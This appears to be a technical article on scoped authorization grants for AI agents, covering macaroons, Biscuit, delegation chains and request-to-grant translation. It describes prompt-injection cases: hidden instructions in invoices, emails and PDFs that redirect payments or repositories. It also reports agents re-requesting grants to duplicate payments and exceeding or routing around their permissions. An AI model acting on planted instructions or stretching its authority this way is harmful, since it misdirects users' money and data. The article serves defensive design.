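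Dividing the uses in advance makes more sense for large numbers of small calls, but some of the allowance may go to waste. If the issuer gives ten locations one use each, a busy location can run out while the other nine uses remain unused. In one of Khan's tests, the program divided 60 units equally among three agents, giving each 20. But it reserved 31 units for every call to be safe, so none of the agents could make a call.

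### Retries after a timeout

A count can also go wrong when nobody knows whether a call succeeded. If the assistant sends the payment and gets no reply, the request may never have reached the bank, or the bank may have paid Acme but its confirmation was lost.

Restoring the use after, say, 30 seconds without a reply could lead the assistant to pay Acme twice, because the first payment may only have been slow. A longer wait doesn't solve the problem, because the sender can't tell a failed request from one whose reply is late. Zhu and Wang therefore keep the use counted against the limit until the bank either confirms the payment or proves that it hasn't happened and can't happen later. If the bank does neither, the use is never restored. This may leave Acme unpaid until the manager checks the bank statement, but that is better than paying twice.

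The assistant might also ask the issuer for a new grant. Xu, Fan and colleagues (2026) studied this behavior in *Beyond Single-Use Tokens*, using 10,152 agent runs across three model families. In each run, they made the outcome of an action, such as a payment or message, uncertain. Agents requested an equivalent action again in 39.8% of runs. The rate was 58% when a confirmation was lost and 46% when there was a timeout. These rates measure how agents react to uncertainty, not how often duplicates occur in everyday use, but they are high enough that designers should expect retries.

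Single-use tokens did not prevent the duplicate payments. The issuer correctly refused to accept any token twice, but it signed a new one for every repeated request. Although the manager had approved only one payment, the agent could use that approval to obtain any number of tokens, each valid for one payment.

Xu and colleagues solve this by having the issuer keep a permanent record of the user's confirmation, the approved action and the number of uses. When the agent asks again, the issuer returns the existing record without granting more uses. They tested this with tokens and with a plain server database that held the same information. Both prevented the duplicates, because the protection comes from the stored record and doesn't depend on the token's format.

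The issuer also must recognize when two requests are for the same action, even if the agent words them differently. In a test on 648 pairs of calls, rules written for each tool reduced the share of equivalent calls that escaped detection from 13.9% to 0.9%.

The bank also has to help prevent duplicate payments. *PACE* (2026) notes that single-use tokens limit how often an agent uses a token, not how often the effect happens in the outside world. After a crash, PACE retries a call only if it can prove that the call was never sent. Xu and colleagues' system can retry more freely because it sends an idempotency key, a label that stays the same across all attempts at one operation. A bank that recognizes the label returns the result of the first payment instead of making another. When Xu and colleagues used a service that ignored the label, duplicates reappeared.

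The agent shouldn't choose this label itself, because if it made up a new one for each attempt, the bank would treat a retry as a separate payment. Xu and colleagues generate the label from the issuer's record of the approval, so every retry of the Acme payment has the same label, even if the assistant crashes and restarts in between.

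## Passing a narrower grant to another agent

Agents often share a job, with a coordinating agent, or orchestrator, dividing the work among sub-agents. If the orchestrator shared its own grant and private key with every sub-agent, which is the simplest arrangement, an attacker who hijacked any one of them would have the authority of the whole job, and even a sub-agent whose only task is to write emails could pay Acme.

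*Crypto-bound identity-verified capability tokens for coordinating distributed AI agents* (Subramanian and Sengupta, 2026) describes a safer arrangement. A user asks a coordinator called Atlas to plan a trip to Paris for up to $5,000. Atlas gives a flight agent a narrower grant, which lets it search for flights and hold seats worth up to $1,500, but not buy them. Once the user approves the whole plan, Atlas revokes the first grants and issues new ones that allow spending, with more precise amounts. An attacker who hijacks the flight agent during planning can use its grant to hold the wrong seats, but not to spend the user's money.

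### Asking the issuer or narrowing offline

*Macaroons* (Birgisson, Politz and colleagues, 2014) compares three ways for one program to give another limited access to a service. The first program can relay the other's requests, ask the service for a more restricted credential, or derive one from the credential it already has. An orchestrator that relays requests has to handle every call, so the practical choice is usually between the other two.

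Under OAuth Token Exchange (RFC 8693, 2020), the assistant sends its token to the authorization server and requests a new one with less authority for the helper. The server can apply its current policy, refuse the request or log it. But Niyikiza points out that every hop requires a request to the server, so nobody can delegate while it is down. The new token can name the agents that handled the task earlier, but these names are only informational and don't let the bank verify that each hop narrowed the authority. *Chain Delegation for OAuth 2.0 Access Tokens* (Liu, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) proposes adding a verifiable record of each delegation.

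Subramanian and Sengupta consider an extra network request acceptable in most cases, because a service that looks up a token's status can reject a revoked one. They are probably right for an office paying invoices, since a request to a server usually takes much less time than a model's next response. Offline narrowing is more useful when a job crosses company boundaries, involves many quick hops or runs on devices with poor connections. *Transaction-Bound Authorization Tokens for Software and AI Agents (SPT-Txn)* (Coetzee, 2026) combines the two approaches, using Token Exchange to issue the first token and letting agents narrow it offline afterwards.

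### Macaroons

Macaroons are credentials that a holder can narrow offline using only a keyed hash. A keyed hash function, such as HMAC, takes a secret key and a message and produces a short tag. Someone without the key can't compute the correct tag for a message, and can't work out the key from a tag. Here is how a bank and the assistant might build a macaroon for the Acme payment:

```
tag0 = HMAC(K,    "payment-4821")      computed by the bank
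tag1 = HMAC(tag0, "account = Acme")    computed by the bank
tag2 = HMAC(tag1, "amount <= 1200")    computed by the bank
tag3 = HMAC(tag2, "time < 09:03")      computed by the assistant
```

`K` is a secret only the bank knows. The bank hashes an identifier with `K` to get the first tag. It then adds two restrictions (caveats) and computes a new tag for each, using the previous tag as the key. The assistant receives the identifier, the two caveats and the last tag, `tag2`, but not `K` or the earlier tags.

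To give a helper less time, the assistant adds a caveat and computes `tag3`, using `tag2` as the key. It doesn't need to contact the bank. It sends the helper the identifier, all three caveats and `tag3`, but keeps `tag2` to itself.

When the helper requests the payment, the bank starts from `K` and recomputes the tags in order. If the last one matches the helper's, nobody has tampered with the list. The bank then allows the payment only if every caveat is true.

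The helper can't remove the time limit, because a macaroon with only the first two caveats needs `tag2`, and the helper can't work backwards from `tag3` to compute it. Deleting or editing an earlier caveat also fails, because it would change every later tag. The helper can add more caveats by using `tag3` as the key, but this never increases its authority. For example, adding "amount <= 5000" would have no effect, because the bank would still enforce the 1,200 limit.

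A caveat can also require proof from another service, which Birgisson and colleagues call the main innovation of macaroons. The assistant might require the company's login service to confirm that the manager is still logged in. The assistant creates a random key for this caveat and includes two encrypted copies, one for the login service and one for the bank. If the manager is logged in, the login service uses the key to create a second macaroon as proof, perhaps valid for only a few seconds. The helper's program ties this proof to the original macaroon, so that nobody can reuse it with a different one, and sends both to the bank. Once the manager logs out, the helper can't get new proofs, so the original macaroon becomes useless when the last proof expires.

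The construction is also fast. In a benchmark by Birgisson and colleagues, computing an HMAC took 2.8 microseconds, compared with 458 for an RSA signature.

A macaroon's main weakness is that checking it requires `K`, and anyone who has `K` can create a macaroon with any authority, so the bank can't safely share `K` with another company's enforcement point. When Neil asked on the OAuth mailing list why agents shouldn't just use macaroons, Niyikiza replied that the enforcement point is often separate from the issuer and may belong to a different organization.

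### Biscuit

Biscuit is a token format that solves this problem with public-key signatures. Anyone with the issuer's public key can check a token, but only the issuer can create one. A token is a series of blocks. According to the Biscuit library's documentation, each block's signature covers the block's content and the public key for the next block.

The issuer signs the first block and gives the assistant the private key for signing the next one. To narrow the token, the assistant uses that key to sign a new block together with a new public key. It then sends the helper the token and the matching private key, but not the old one. The helper can't remove the assistant's block, because the shortened token would need the old private key to be valid. A holder can also seal a token by replacing the private key with a final signature, so that nobody can add more blocks.

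Biscuit also changes how holders write restrictions. A macaroon caveat is just a string of bytes, so each service has to design its own way of writing and testing it. Clever Cloud's *Biscuit, the foundation for your authorization systems* (2021) gives this as the reason for using a language based on Datalog, in which facts state what is true and queries search for matching facts. A token for the Acme payment might contain:

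```
// first block, from the issuer
right("acme_account", "pay");
right("march_invoice", "read");

// second block, from the assistant
check if operation("pay"), amount($a), $a <= 1200;
```

For each request, the bank supplies facts such as `operation("pay")` and `amount(1200)`. The assistant's check passes only for payments of at most 1,200, so the helper can no longer use the token to read the invoice.

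Later blocks may also contain facts, so a dishonest helper could add `right("stranger_account", "pay")`. This has no effect under the default settings in the Biscuit specification, because the bank checks for a right to make the payment using only its own facts and those in the issuer's block.

Biscuit is working software, with releases in 2025 and, according to the Eclipse Foundation, implementations in five programming languages. But it is a bearer token, so anyone who copies it can use it. It also requires a Datalog engine at every enforcement point. *Agent Delegation Chain*, a draft submitted to the IETF, objects that Biscuit uses its own binary format instead of the signed JSON that OAuth software already handles.

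### A two-hop chain for the invoice

Niyikiza's Attenuating Authorization Tokens use signed JSON and bind each grant to its holder's key. In the invoice job, the assistant might give the payment to a finance agent, which checks the invoice and then asks a payment helper to contact the bank. This takes three grants:

| | First grant | Second grant | Third grant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signer | issuer | assistant | finance agent |
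| Holder | assistant | finance agent | payment helper |
| Tools | read, pay, email | read, pay | pay |
| Amount | 0 to 1,200 | 0 to 1,200 | exactly 1,200 |
| Expiry | 9:10 | 9:05 | 9:03 |
| Depth | 0 of 2 | 1 of 2 | 2 of 2 |

Here is the third grant in Niyikiza's format, with invented and shortened keys and hashes:

```json
{
  "jti": "grant-acme-03",
  "iss": "urn:ietf:params:oauth:jwk-thumbprint:sha-256:Fin7...",
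  "iat": 1775034090,
  "exp": 1775034180,
  "del_depth": 2,
  "del_max_depth": 2,
  "par_hash": "q81X...",
  "cnf": { "jwk": { "kty": "OKP", "crv": "Ed25519", "x": "Pay3..." } },
  "authorization_details": [{
    "type": "attenuating_agent_token",
    "tools": {
      "send_payment": {
        "to_account": { "constraint_type": "exact",
                        "value": "DE89370400440532013000" },
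        "amount": { "constraint_type": "exact", "value": 1200 },
        "currency": { "constraint_type": "exact", "value": "EUR" }
      }
    }
  }]
}
```

The `iss` field contains a fingerprint of the finance agent's public key, and `cnf` contains the payment helper's public key.

The helper sends the bank all three grants with its call. The bank verifies the first grant with the issuer's public key, which it already trusts. That grant contains the assistant's public key, which the bank uses to verify the second grant. The second contains the finance agent's key, used to verify the third, and the third contains the helper's key, used to verify the signature on the call. If any check fails, the bank refuses the payment.

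A grant is typically 1 to 4 kilobytes, so a chain of grants can exceed the 4 to 8 kilobytes that many web proxies allow for request headers. Niyikiza recommends sending the chain in the request body.

### The six invariants

Valid signatures alone don't show that each grant is narrower than the last, so Niyikiza defines six invariants, or rules that a chain must always satisfy. They cover delegation authority, depth, lifetime, capability, the hash link to the parent, and proof of possession.

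Delegation authority means that only a grant's holder may derive another grant from it. The second grant names the finance agent's key, so that agent must sign the third grant. The third grant's `iss` field must also match the key's fingerprint. Someone who has only a copy of the second grant can't derive another grant from it.

The depth rule limits how many times agents can pass authority on. Each grant's depth must be exactly one more than its parent's, and a holder can lower the maximum but never raise it. Because the issuer allowed two hops, the payment helper can't create a fourth grant. Niyikiza warns that if the limit is too low, an agent that can't derive a narrower grant may let others use its broader one.

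Under the lifetime rule, a child grant cannot expire after its parent. It also cannot have an earlier issue time than its parent, which would suggest forgery or a manipulated clock.

Proof of possession applies to the last grant in the chain, so the payment helper must sign the call with its own key. The helper also has copies of the first two grants, because the bank needs the whole chain, but it can't use them without their holders' keys. Neil pointed out that macaroons are stricter, because adding a caveat removes the previous tag from what the recipient gets. In Niyikiza's format, someone who stole the assistant's key could take the first grant from the helper's copy of the chain and use it.

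Passing on the whole chain also reveals the contents of earlier grants, because the grants are signed but not encrypted. If the assistant gave a mail helper an email-only grant, the helper could still read Acme's account number in the parent grant.

### Testing whether a child is narrower

Under the capability invariant, a child grant can't include a tool that its parent lacks. If the parent has rules for a tool's arguments, the child must have rules for exactly the same arguments.

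The finance agent cannot add a rule for a `memo` argument to the third grant. The parent, the second grant, has no such rule, so under closed-world mode it forbids any payment with a memo, and the third grant would permit calls that its parent forbids. The agent also cannot remove the currency rule, because the parent requires every payment to specify a currency. A child may introduce new rules only if its parent places no limits on the tool's arguments.

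The enforcement point then compares the rules for each argument. The child's rule must pass a test known as subsumption, which means that the parent must accept every value that the child accepts. In symbols, child(*v*) ⇒ parent(*v*) for every value *v*. Here are some pairs under Niyikiza's rules:

| Parent's rule | Child's rule | Result |
|---|---|---|
| amount from 0 to 1,200 | amount from 0 to 500 | valid |
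| amount from 0 to 1,200 | amount exactly 1,200 | valid |
| amount from 0 to 1,200 | amount at most 500, with no minimum | invalid: accepts minus 5,000 |
| either of two invoice files | any file except the April invoice | invalid: accepts the payroll file |
| any subject line | exactly "Acme receipt" | valid |
| recipients include the accountant | recipients include the accountant and the manager | valid: fewer lists qualify |
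| amount from 0 to 1,200 | amount either 400 or 800 | invalid, although narrower |
| any supplier except two in dispute | exactly Acme | invalid, although narrower |

The last two pairs fail because the enforcement point must reject any combination of rule types that the draft doesn't explicitly permit. This is safe but can be inconvenient. For example, a finance agent that may pay any supplier except two can't give a helper a grant for Acme alone, only one that excludes more suppliers. The issuer can avoid this by placing the original rule inside `all`, because a child may add clauses to an `all` rule, including one that permits only Acme.

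Niyikiza describes the capability invariant as novel, whereas the other five rely on established techniques. An automated search found no counterexamples in cases with up to eight constraints and eight values, which is encouraging but doesn't prove that the comparison works for larger cases.

Macaroons don't need this comparison, because the service tests each call against every caveat. Niyikiza's enforcement point tests the call's arguments only against the last grant, so it must first check that this grant is narrower than all the others. Coetzee also requires each grant to be narrower, but tests the call against every grant in the chain. If a child grant omitted the 1,200-euro limit, Niyikiza's enforcement point would reject the chain, while Coetzee's would apply the parent's limit.

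Checking each call against every grant in the chain seems more robust, because a mistake in comparing two rules then wouldn't give an agent more authority. It should also add little work, since the enforcement point already has every grant. Comparing the rules is still useful because anyone with the chain can spot an overly broad grant before an agent tries to use it.

### Linking a child to one parent

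The hash link is for cases where an agent has grants for several similar tasks. For example, the assistant might have the invoice grant and another for paying Acme a 2,000-euro deposit on new desks. Both grants specify the same account and assistant key. The assistant uses the invoice grant to derive a payment-only grant for a helper, with a limit of 1,200 euros.

Without a hash link, a helper with copies of both parent grants could present its own grant as a child of the deposit grant. The bank would accept the chain as long as the child expired no later than the deposit grant. The signature would be valid because the assistant holds both parent grants, the depth would be correct, and the tool and amount would be within the deposit grant's limits.

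The payment would still go to Acme and stay within 1,200 euros, but the bank would link it to the wrong task. If the invoice grant allowed one payment and the helper had already made it, a shared counter would block a second. But the counter would still show one use left under the deposit grant, so the helper could use that grant to pay Acme again. The helper could also use it to pay the invoice after that task had been cancelled.

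To prevent this, the assistant includes a SHA-256 hash of the parent's exact signed content in the child's `par_hash` field. The bank hashes the parent it receives and rejects the chain if the two hashes differ. Because each grant has its own identifier, even two grants with identical permissions have different hashes. The helper can't change `par_hash` without invalidating the assistant's signature, but the assistant can still sign a new child under either parent.

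### A misled agent in the middle

An agent can follow all six invariants and still narrow a grant in an attacker's favor. Suppose the manager has invoices from two suppliers, Acme and Borealis, and wants the assistant to pay whichever is due first. The grant permits a payment to either account. The finance agent reads a hidden instruction in Borealis's invoice, concludes that this invoice is due first, and gives the payment helper a grant that permits payment only to Borealis.

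This is a valid narrowing because it permits one account instead of two. The payment helper may be honest, but it now cannot pay Acme. Niyikiza acknowledges the problem and cites it as a reason to limit delegation depth, because each hop adds another agent whose judgment the enforcement point has to trust.

The chain shows which key passed authority to which, but not why. It also doesn't identify the people or companies behind the keys, so operators have to keep track of that themselves. An agent can add a note such as "March invoice" to a grant, and the agent's signature protects the note from changes. But the enforcement point doesn't interpret the note or require child grants to repeat it.

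Coetzee's tokens include a code that represents the person who authorized the first token without revealing their name. The enforcement point rejects a chain if this code changes at any hop. The unchanged code links the payment to the manager's authorization, but it doesn't show that the manager wanted to pay Borealis.

*Intelligent AI Delegation*, a February 2026 paper by Google DeepMind researchers, proposes Delegation Capability Tokens, which build on macaroons or Biscuit. Niyikiza cites the paper's argument that each delegation should explicitly transfer authority, responsibility and trust within a bounded scope. A chain of grants transfers authority well. It can also provide evidence that the finance agent chose Borealis, but it can't show who is responsible for the mistake or whether the assistant should have trusted the finance agent with the choice.

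## Turning a user's request into a grant

Every grant in a delegation chain takes its limits from the first one, so a mistake in the first grant reaches every agent below it. A person or program has to write that first grant by translating a request such as "pay Acme's March invoice" into tool names and argument limits. The enforcement point can't correct a bad translation. If the grant names the wrong account, it will allow payments to that account and refuse payments to the right one.

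### From the manager's words to a record

*Intent-Governed Tool Authorization for AI Agents* (Zhu and Wang, 2026) separates several things that people call "intent". Expressed intent is the user's stated request. Inferred intent is a model's or program's reading of that request. Authorized intent is the part of that reading that existing company policy permits. An intent certificate, the paper's term for the operational record, is the short-lived set of limits that the enforcement point applies. None of these is the user's state of mind, which no software can observe.

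The office manager's expressed intent includes Acme, March, 1,200 euros and the accountant. Software has to infer which file and which accountant the manager means, and whether 1,200 euros is a ceiling or an exact sum. If company policy requires a second signature above 1,000 euros, the authorized intent excludes the payment. The final record contains a file path, an account number and an email address, none of which the manager mentioned.

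Only the user's authenticated message may shape a certificate, not attachments, tool results or the assistant's earlier replies. A certificate can narrow the authority that company policy allows but can't expand it. If the software's interpretation of the message is uncertain, it prompts the user to clarify.

Even an inaccurate certificate never lets an agent exceed company policy. But a certificate keeps the agent within the user's request only if it is accurate and the enforcement point can predict what each call will do. For example, a request to create an entry for 23.50 should produce a limit that blocks an entry for 2,350. If the certificate leaves out the amount, company policy may well allow the larger entry.

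Zhu and Wang had three open-weight models write certificates for 55 requests each, and the main problem was that the models left out such details. The models identified the kind of action, such as reading or deleting, in 73% to 85% of cases, but got the limits on resources right in only 18% to 58%.

In a test of the whole system, across 198 trials involving an attack or an ambiguous request, the system accepted 40 drafts of actions that went beyond the request but executed none of them. In 24 of the 40, the amount was inflated and the certificate's limits were missing or too weak to catch it. The system also completed none of the 108 legitimate tasks without human review. Of these, 36 ended as drafts, and most of the rest failed because the model wrote a malformed call. The absence of unsafe executions is therefore weak evidence of safety, because the system didn't complete legitimate tasks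 on its own either. Newer models would probably write better certificates and calls.

### Rules from developers and users

A developer can write the rules before any user makes a request. *AGENTCAP* (2026) did this for its tests, writing each policy from the tool descriptions and the tasks and then freezing it. An attacker can't influence a policy that is already fixed. But the developer of an office assistant doesn't know about Acme's invoice, so the narrowest practical rule might be "pay any supplier on file, up to 5,000 euros".

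Such rules work better as an outer limit. *Progent* lets developers, employers and users set fixed policies that apply to every task, and a policy for a single task can't permit a call that these fixed policies forbid. Hand-written rules can be very effective when the people writing them know the tools well, and they reduced attack success to zero in one of *Progent*'s tests. But *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) warns that writing them is error-prone.

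A consent screen seems like a natural place to set limits because users know what they want. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) tested this with 113 people who didn't work in software. Each supervised a simulated assistant through a day of 18 actions. Eleven actions were necessary for the assigned tasks, and the other seven, such as buying an airport lounge pass or reading private messages, went beyond them.

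One group approved or denied every action. In the second group, a model allowed some actions and referred the rest to the participant. The third group set rules in advance, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four categories: spending money, sending or publishing, deleting, and reading private information.

The people who set rules blocked about 40% of the unrequested actions, compared with 60% for those who decided on every action and 54% for those with help from a model. The rule-setters had chosen "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, which only postponed the decision. When the assistant then asked them about an unrequested action, they approved it 67% of the time, compared with 40% for the group that decided on every action.

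It isn't clear why they approved more. Setting rules may have made them feel protected, and Yan also added some people to this group after random assignment had ended. Not every approval was a mistake. All 31 who were asked let the assistant phone the airport to confirm a flight, which many travelers would welcome. But nearly half let it announce publicly that they were traveling. The study suggests that people are reluctant to commit to limits in advance, as a grant requires them to do.

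Broad categories such as "spending money" also need a step that decides which tools they cover. When Yan used a model for this step, a simulated "never" rule failed to block 14% of the tools it should have covered.

### Models that read only the request

A language model can write the grant before the agent opens any email or document, so that instructions hidden in them can't affect the grant. Auth0's *Intent, Not Just Permissions* describes a simple version. The application gives a model the user's request and a list of tools, and asks which ones the task needs. For "schedule a meeting with the design team", the model returns only the calendar tool. The application records that permission, and the enforcement service refuses calls to the messaging tool.

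This protection disappears if the user pastes hostile text into the request itself. The request may also be unclear. Auth0 points out that "schedule a meeting" could include checking availability, booking a room and notifying the team.

Enforcement stops an agent from exceeding the permissions that the model inferred. But if the model wrongly included a tool for exporting contacts, enforcement would let the agent export them. Auth0, which sells the enforcement service, is therefore only half right when it argues that enforcement makes the system work "even when inference gets it wrong".

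These errors can be hard to spot because a wrong policy may look well formed. *Structured Decomposition for Reliable LLM-Generated Access Control Policies* (2026) tested a model that wrote each policy in a single attempt. Of the policies that should have denied something, 62.5% were wrong in meaning. Some had no active rule forbidding the action. In another common error, "the assigned nurse" became anyone with the role of nurse. A model could similarly turn "the accountant" into anyone in the accounts department.

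People also make mistakes when choosing permissions. *Dynamic Capability Scoping for Enterprise AI Agents* (2026) compared a model's choice of permissions with human choices on 60 records. A review attributed half of the 20 disagreements to human error.

### The ASTRA experiment

The difficulty grows with the number of tools a task needs. El Helou, Troiani and colleagues at Cisco measured this with the ASTRA dataset in *Delegated Authorization for Agents Constrained to Semantic Task-to-Scope Matching* (2025). In their design, a trusted proxy sends the user's original request to the authorization server, so the server doesn't have to rely on the agent's account of the task. When the agent asks for permission to use a tool, the server checks whether the task requires that tool.

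To build the dataset, the researchers collected 352 tools from 12 MCP servers. They drew sets of one, two or three tools from the same server and had GPT-4o write three realistic tasks for each set that didn't ask for the tools directly. They then simulated correct and incorrect tool requests. Of the incorrect requests, 80% were for an unneeded tool on the same server and 20% were for a tool on an unrelated server.

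They compared two ways of checking a request. In the first, a model describes the ideal tool for the task, and software finds the available tool whose description is closest in meaning. The server approves the request only if the agent asked for that tool and the match is close enough. This method was right 77% of the time on single-tool tasks, but it approved only 55% of the tools that tasks needed.

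In the second, GPT-4o sees the task and one requested tool and judges whether the tool is suitable. This worked much better, but its performance fell as tasks needed more tools. The researchers also tested it on tasks from Toucan, a public dataset:

| Tools the task needs | Accuracy on ASTRA | Needed tools approved, ASTRA | Needed tools approved, Toucan |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 96% | 99% | 100% |
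| 2 | 86% | 82% | 88% |
| 3 | 72% | 57% | 86% |

The effect on whole tasks is worse, because rejecting one necessary tool can stop a task. If errors were independent, a 57% chance of approving each tool would mean approving all the necessary tools in only about 19% of three-tool tasks, such as the invoice job. El Helou and colleagues report a false negative rate of 78% for three-tool tasks when they combine the decisions, close to the 81% this estimate implies.

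The number of tools is only one cause. Toucan's tasks often list the necessary actions one by one, while ASTRA's leave more for the model to infer, which probably explains the large gap in the last row. The model also judged each tool separately, so a tool that looks up an identifier may seem irrelevant if the model doesn't know that another tool needs that identifier.

GPT-4o is an old model, so these percentages are a poor guide to what current models can do. The test was also easier than writing a full grant, because the server only had to approve the right tools, not choose an account number or a maximum amount.

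### Progent: a model with a check on expansion

*Progent* also has a model write the first policy from the request, but then lets the model revise it as the agent learns more. In its main example, a user asks an agent to carry out the to-do list in an email from Alice. The process works as follows:

1. A model writes a policy from the request alone. It allows only a search for an email from Alice with the right subject line.
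2. The email asks for a summary of the user's recent emails, posted to the user's Slack account. The model proposes adding tools to read emails, look up the account and post a message.
3. The SMT solver that compares policies finds that the new one would permit calls that the old one forbade. This is an expansion, so it needs approval.
4. After approval, the agent looks up the user's Slack name, and the model proposes limiting messages to that recipient. The solver confirms that this only narrows the policy, and the change takes effect automatically.
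5. One of the recent emails contains a hidden instruction to forward the inbox to a stranger. If this fools the model into proposing the email-sending tool, the solver detects another expansion, and the approver can refuse it.

Before revising the policy, the model decides whether the last call could justify a change, without seeing the call's result. This gives hostile text fewer chances to influence the policy.

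The solver can detect when a policy has grown, but it can't determine whether the expansion should be allowed. The legitimate expansion in step 2 and the hostile one in step 5 both came from text in an email. *Progent* leaves the decision to an approver, which can be a person or a preset rule, such as one that refuses every expansion.

*Progent* reduced the attack success rate from 39.9% to 1.0% on AgentDojo, a set of everyday agent tasks with planted prompt injections, and from 70.3% to 3.9% on a second benchmark, ASB. On both, the agent completed about as many legitimate tasks as before. The agents and the policy writer used GPT-4o.

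For these tests, the researchers automatically approved every expansion to simulate a careless user. The solver's check blocked nothing, so the low rates depended on the model writing good policies. Without any revisions, the first policy reduced attack success on AgentDojo to 2.5%. This is good evidence for writing the policy before the agent reads anything.

When a person reviewed the first policy and each expansion, the rate fell to zero. But the researchers assumed that this person would never allow unrestricted payments or approve a malicious recipient, so the result shows what an ideal reviewer could achieve. Only 6% of the revisions were expansions and needed approval, which is a more useful finding for real users.

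### IntentCap: a model with a check on sources

*LLM Agent Capabilities Should Follow Task Intent and Context Source* (Zheng, Zhang and Mao, 2026) describes IntentCap, which also checks where each value in a grant came from. In the paper's example, a user selects two PDFs and asks an agent to extract the tables, save them as spreadsheets and create one issue in the GitHub repository `org/proj`.

1. Software labels each input by its source: the user's request, workflow instructions, tool descriptions, or the runtime environment, which includes files and tool results.
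2. Another component works out the most that the user has authorized. It uses only structured parts of the message, here the two selected files and the named repository.
3. A language model proposes a grant to create one issue in `org/proj`, with text based on the PDFs.
4. A conventional program, the checker, confirms that each value comes from a permitted source and that the grant stays within what the user authorized. The repository must match a specific part of the user's message, while the text of the issue may come from the PDFs.
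5. The agent creates the issue, and the grant expires.

If hidden text in a PDF makes the model propose `attacker/repo` instead, the checker refuses because nothing in the user's message supports that name. It would also catch an innocent mistake, such as software misreading a table heading as the repository name. IntentCap doesn't let a document pasted into the user's message supply a destination or an approval.

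Zheng and colleagues replayed 3,746 security-sensitive events from four benchmarks, and the checker accepted no unsafe ones. When they removed the distinction between the four sources in another test, the checker wrongly accepted 94% of the 3,823 events it should have refused, so it depends on the source labels. But replaying recorded events is easier than defending a live agent against an attacker who adapts. The researchers have not yet measured how often attacks on a live agent succeed, or tested attacks on the labels.

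### The account on a forged invoice

Suppose a criminal sends the manager a copy of Acme's March invoice with a different account number. The fake invoice contains no hidden instructions, so a filter for prompt injection has nothing to find. If the software copies the account number from the invoice into the grant, the issuer signs a permission to pay the criminal 1,200 euros, and the payment will pass every check.

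IntentCap's rules would prevent this, because a document can't supply a destination. But the manager's message doesn't include an account number either. The issuer needs another source for it, preferably one that the sender of an invoice can't change:

| Value in the grant | What the manager said | Safer source |
|---|---|---|
| invoice file | "Acme's March invoice" | a file the manager selects |
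| Acme's account | nothing | a supplier record that predates the invoice |
| amount | "1,200 euros" | the request |
| accountant's address | "the accountant" | the company directory |
| receipt file | "the receipt" | the payment tool's result |

Auth0 discusses the same problem with a request to post in "the design channel", where the permission needs the channel's actual identifier. If the software can't find a match, it should ask the user to be more specific. Granting access to every channel instead would remove the limit that the permission is meant to set.

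A lookup is only as reliable as the record it reads. If an employee updated Acme's account last week because of a fraudulent email, the supplier record will produce the same bad grant as the forged invoice. Showing the manager the 22-character account number for approval probably wouldn't help, since few people know a supplier's number by heart. A warning that the account differs from the one used in February would be more useful.

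### Arguments that nobody knows at the start

Some requests can't be fully translated into a grant in advance. If the manager wants to pay Acme or Borealis, whichever is due first, nobody knows the payee until someone reads the invoices.

Zhu and Wang split such jobs into separate certificates. When a user asks an agent to find duplicate records and delete the one the user picks, the first certificate allows only searching and displaying. After the user chooses a record, the system issues a second certificate that allows the agent to delete only that record. Similarly, the assistant could read all the invoices and then ask the manager to confirm the payee and amount. A hostile invoice might still distort what the assistant reports, but it couldn't trigger a payment by itself.

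The issuer could avoid the second approval by permitting one payment of up to 1,200 euros to any supplier on file. This would prevent payment to anyone not on file, but it wouldn't stop a hidden instruction like the one in Borealis's invoice.

A simpler design from Auth0 skips the planning step and asks the user only when the agent tries a tool it has no permission to use. If the agent is working in the background, the request can go to the user's phone. This design suits exploratory work, but by the time the user decides, the agent may already have read hostile text. Other systems ask the user to approve a record of the whole task, then derive each grant from it.

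Users also change their minds. Someone who asked for a meeting may later want the agent to send out the agenda, which the original grant won't allow.

### Too wide or too narrow

A grant that is too wide leaves spare authority for an attacker or a mistaken agent to use. In *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), software practitioners described agents that stayed within their permissions but did more than they were asked to. A grant that is too narrow blocks part of the job, so the agent may look for another way to do it or ask the user for more authority.

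Models can grant too much access and too little on the same task. *Task-Conditioned Least-Privilege Learning for Executable Terminal and MCP Agents* (Tu and Tu, 2026) cites a benchmark called AuthBench, in which leading models withheld access that a task needed while granting access that it didn't. Designers therefore can't correct both errors by making every grant wider or narrower.

The harm from each of the two errors also depends on the tool. *Dynamic Capability Scoping for Enterprise AI Agents* counts a wrongly granted permission in its highest risk tier three times as heavily as one in a lower tier. By the same logic, the assistant might have permission to read any invoice in the folder but to pay only one exact account. Unnecessarily blocking it from reading a file would waste the manager's time, while letting it read an extra invoice would usually do little harm.

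Narrow grants can reduce security if they produce so many requests that people stop reading them. Tu and Tu report Anthropic's finding that users accepted about 93% of permission prompts in its coding tool. That figure doesn't prove carelessness, because most of the actions may have been fine. But practitioners in *Let the Agent Do It?* admitted to clicking through familiar prompts and sometimes skipping review under time pressure. *Habituation at the Gate* (2026) found a similar trend among people who review agent-written code. Of those whose approval rate changed noticeably over time, 65% became more likely to approve.

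*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analyzed 290 reports of agents mishandling files, and problems with user review contributed to 105. In 80 reports, users had set the agent to run without asking, often because they would otherwise have had to answer hundreds of prompts per session. In 31, the approval prompt didn't explain what the action would do. For example, `python3 setup.py` looks routine, but it can run any code in that script.

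Designers should therefore save prompts for important decisions that a person can judge. For the Acme payment, the manager could approve a single prompt showing the supplier's name, the amount and that the account matches earlier payments. This would probably be safer than separate prompts for reading the invoice, paying it and sending the receipt.

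## How far grants limit the damage

An agent's blast radius is the most harm that anyone could do with the authority it holds. To find it for a grant, take every sequence of calls that the enforcement point would allow and pick the one with the greatest loss:

*B*(*G*) = max *L*(*s*), over all sequences *s* that grant *G* allows

Here *L*(*s*) is the loss from sequence *s*. The maximum has to cover sequences, because a limit on each payment doesn't limit the total.

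Suppose the office's bank account holds 80,000 euros, and the assistant has a standing payment key that works for 90 days and can pay anyone. A hijacked assistant could send the whole 80,000 to a stranger, plus whatever customers pay in over the 90 days. The task grant allows one payment of up to 1,200 euros to Acme within ten minutes. Leaving out one limit at a time shows how much each contributes:

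| Authority | Most it can pay out | To whom |
|---|---|---|
| Standing key | 80,000 euros plus later deposits | anyone |
| Full task grant | 1,200 euros | Acme |
| No use count | 80,000 euros in 67 payments | Acme |
| No maximum amount | 80,000 euros in one payment | Acme |
| No rule for the account | 1,200 euros | anyone |
| No expiry | 1,200 euros, at any later date | Acme |

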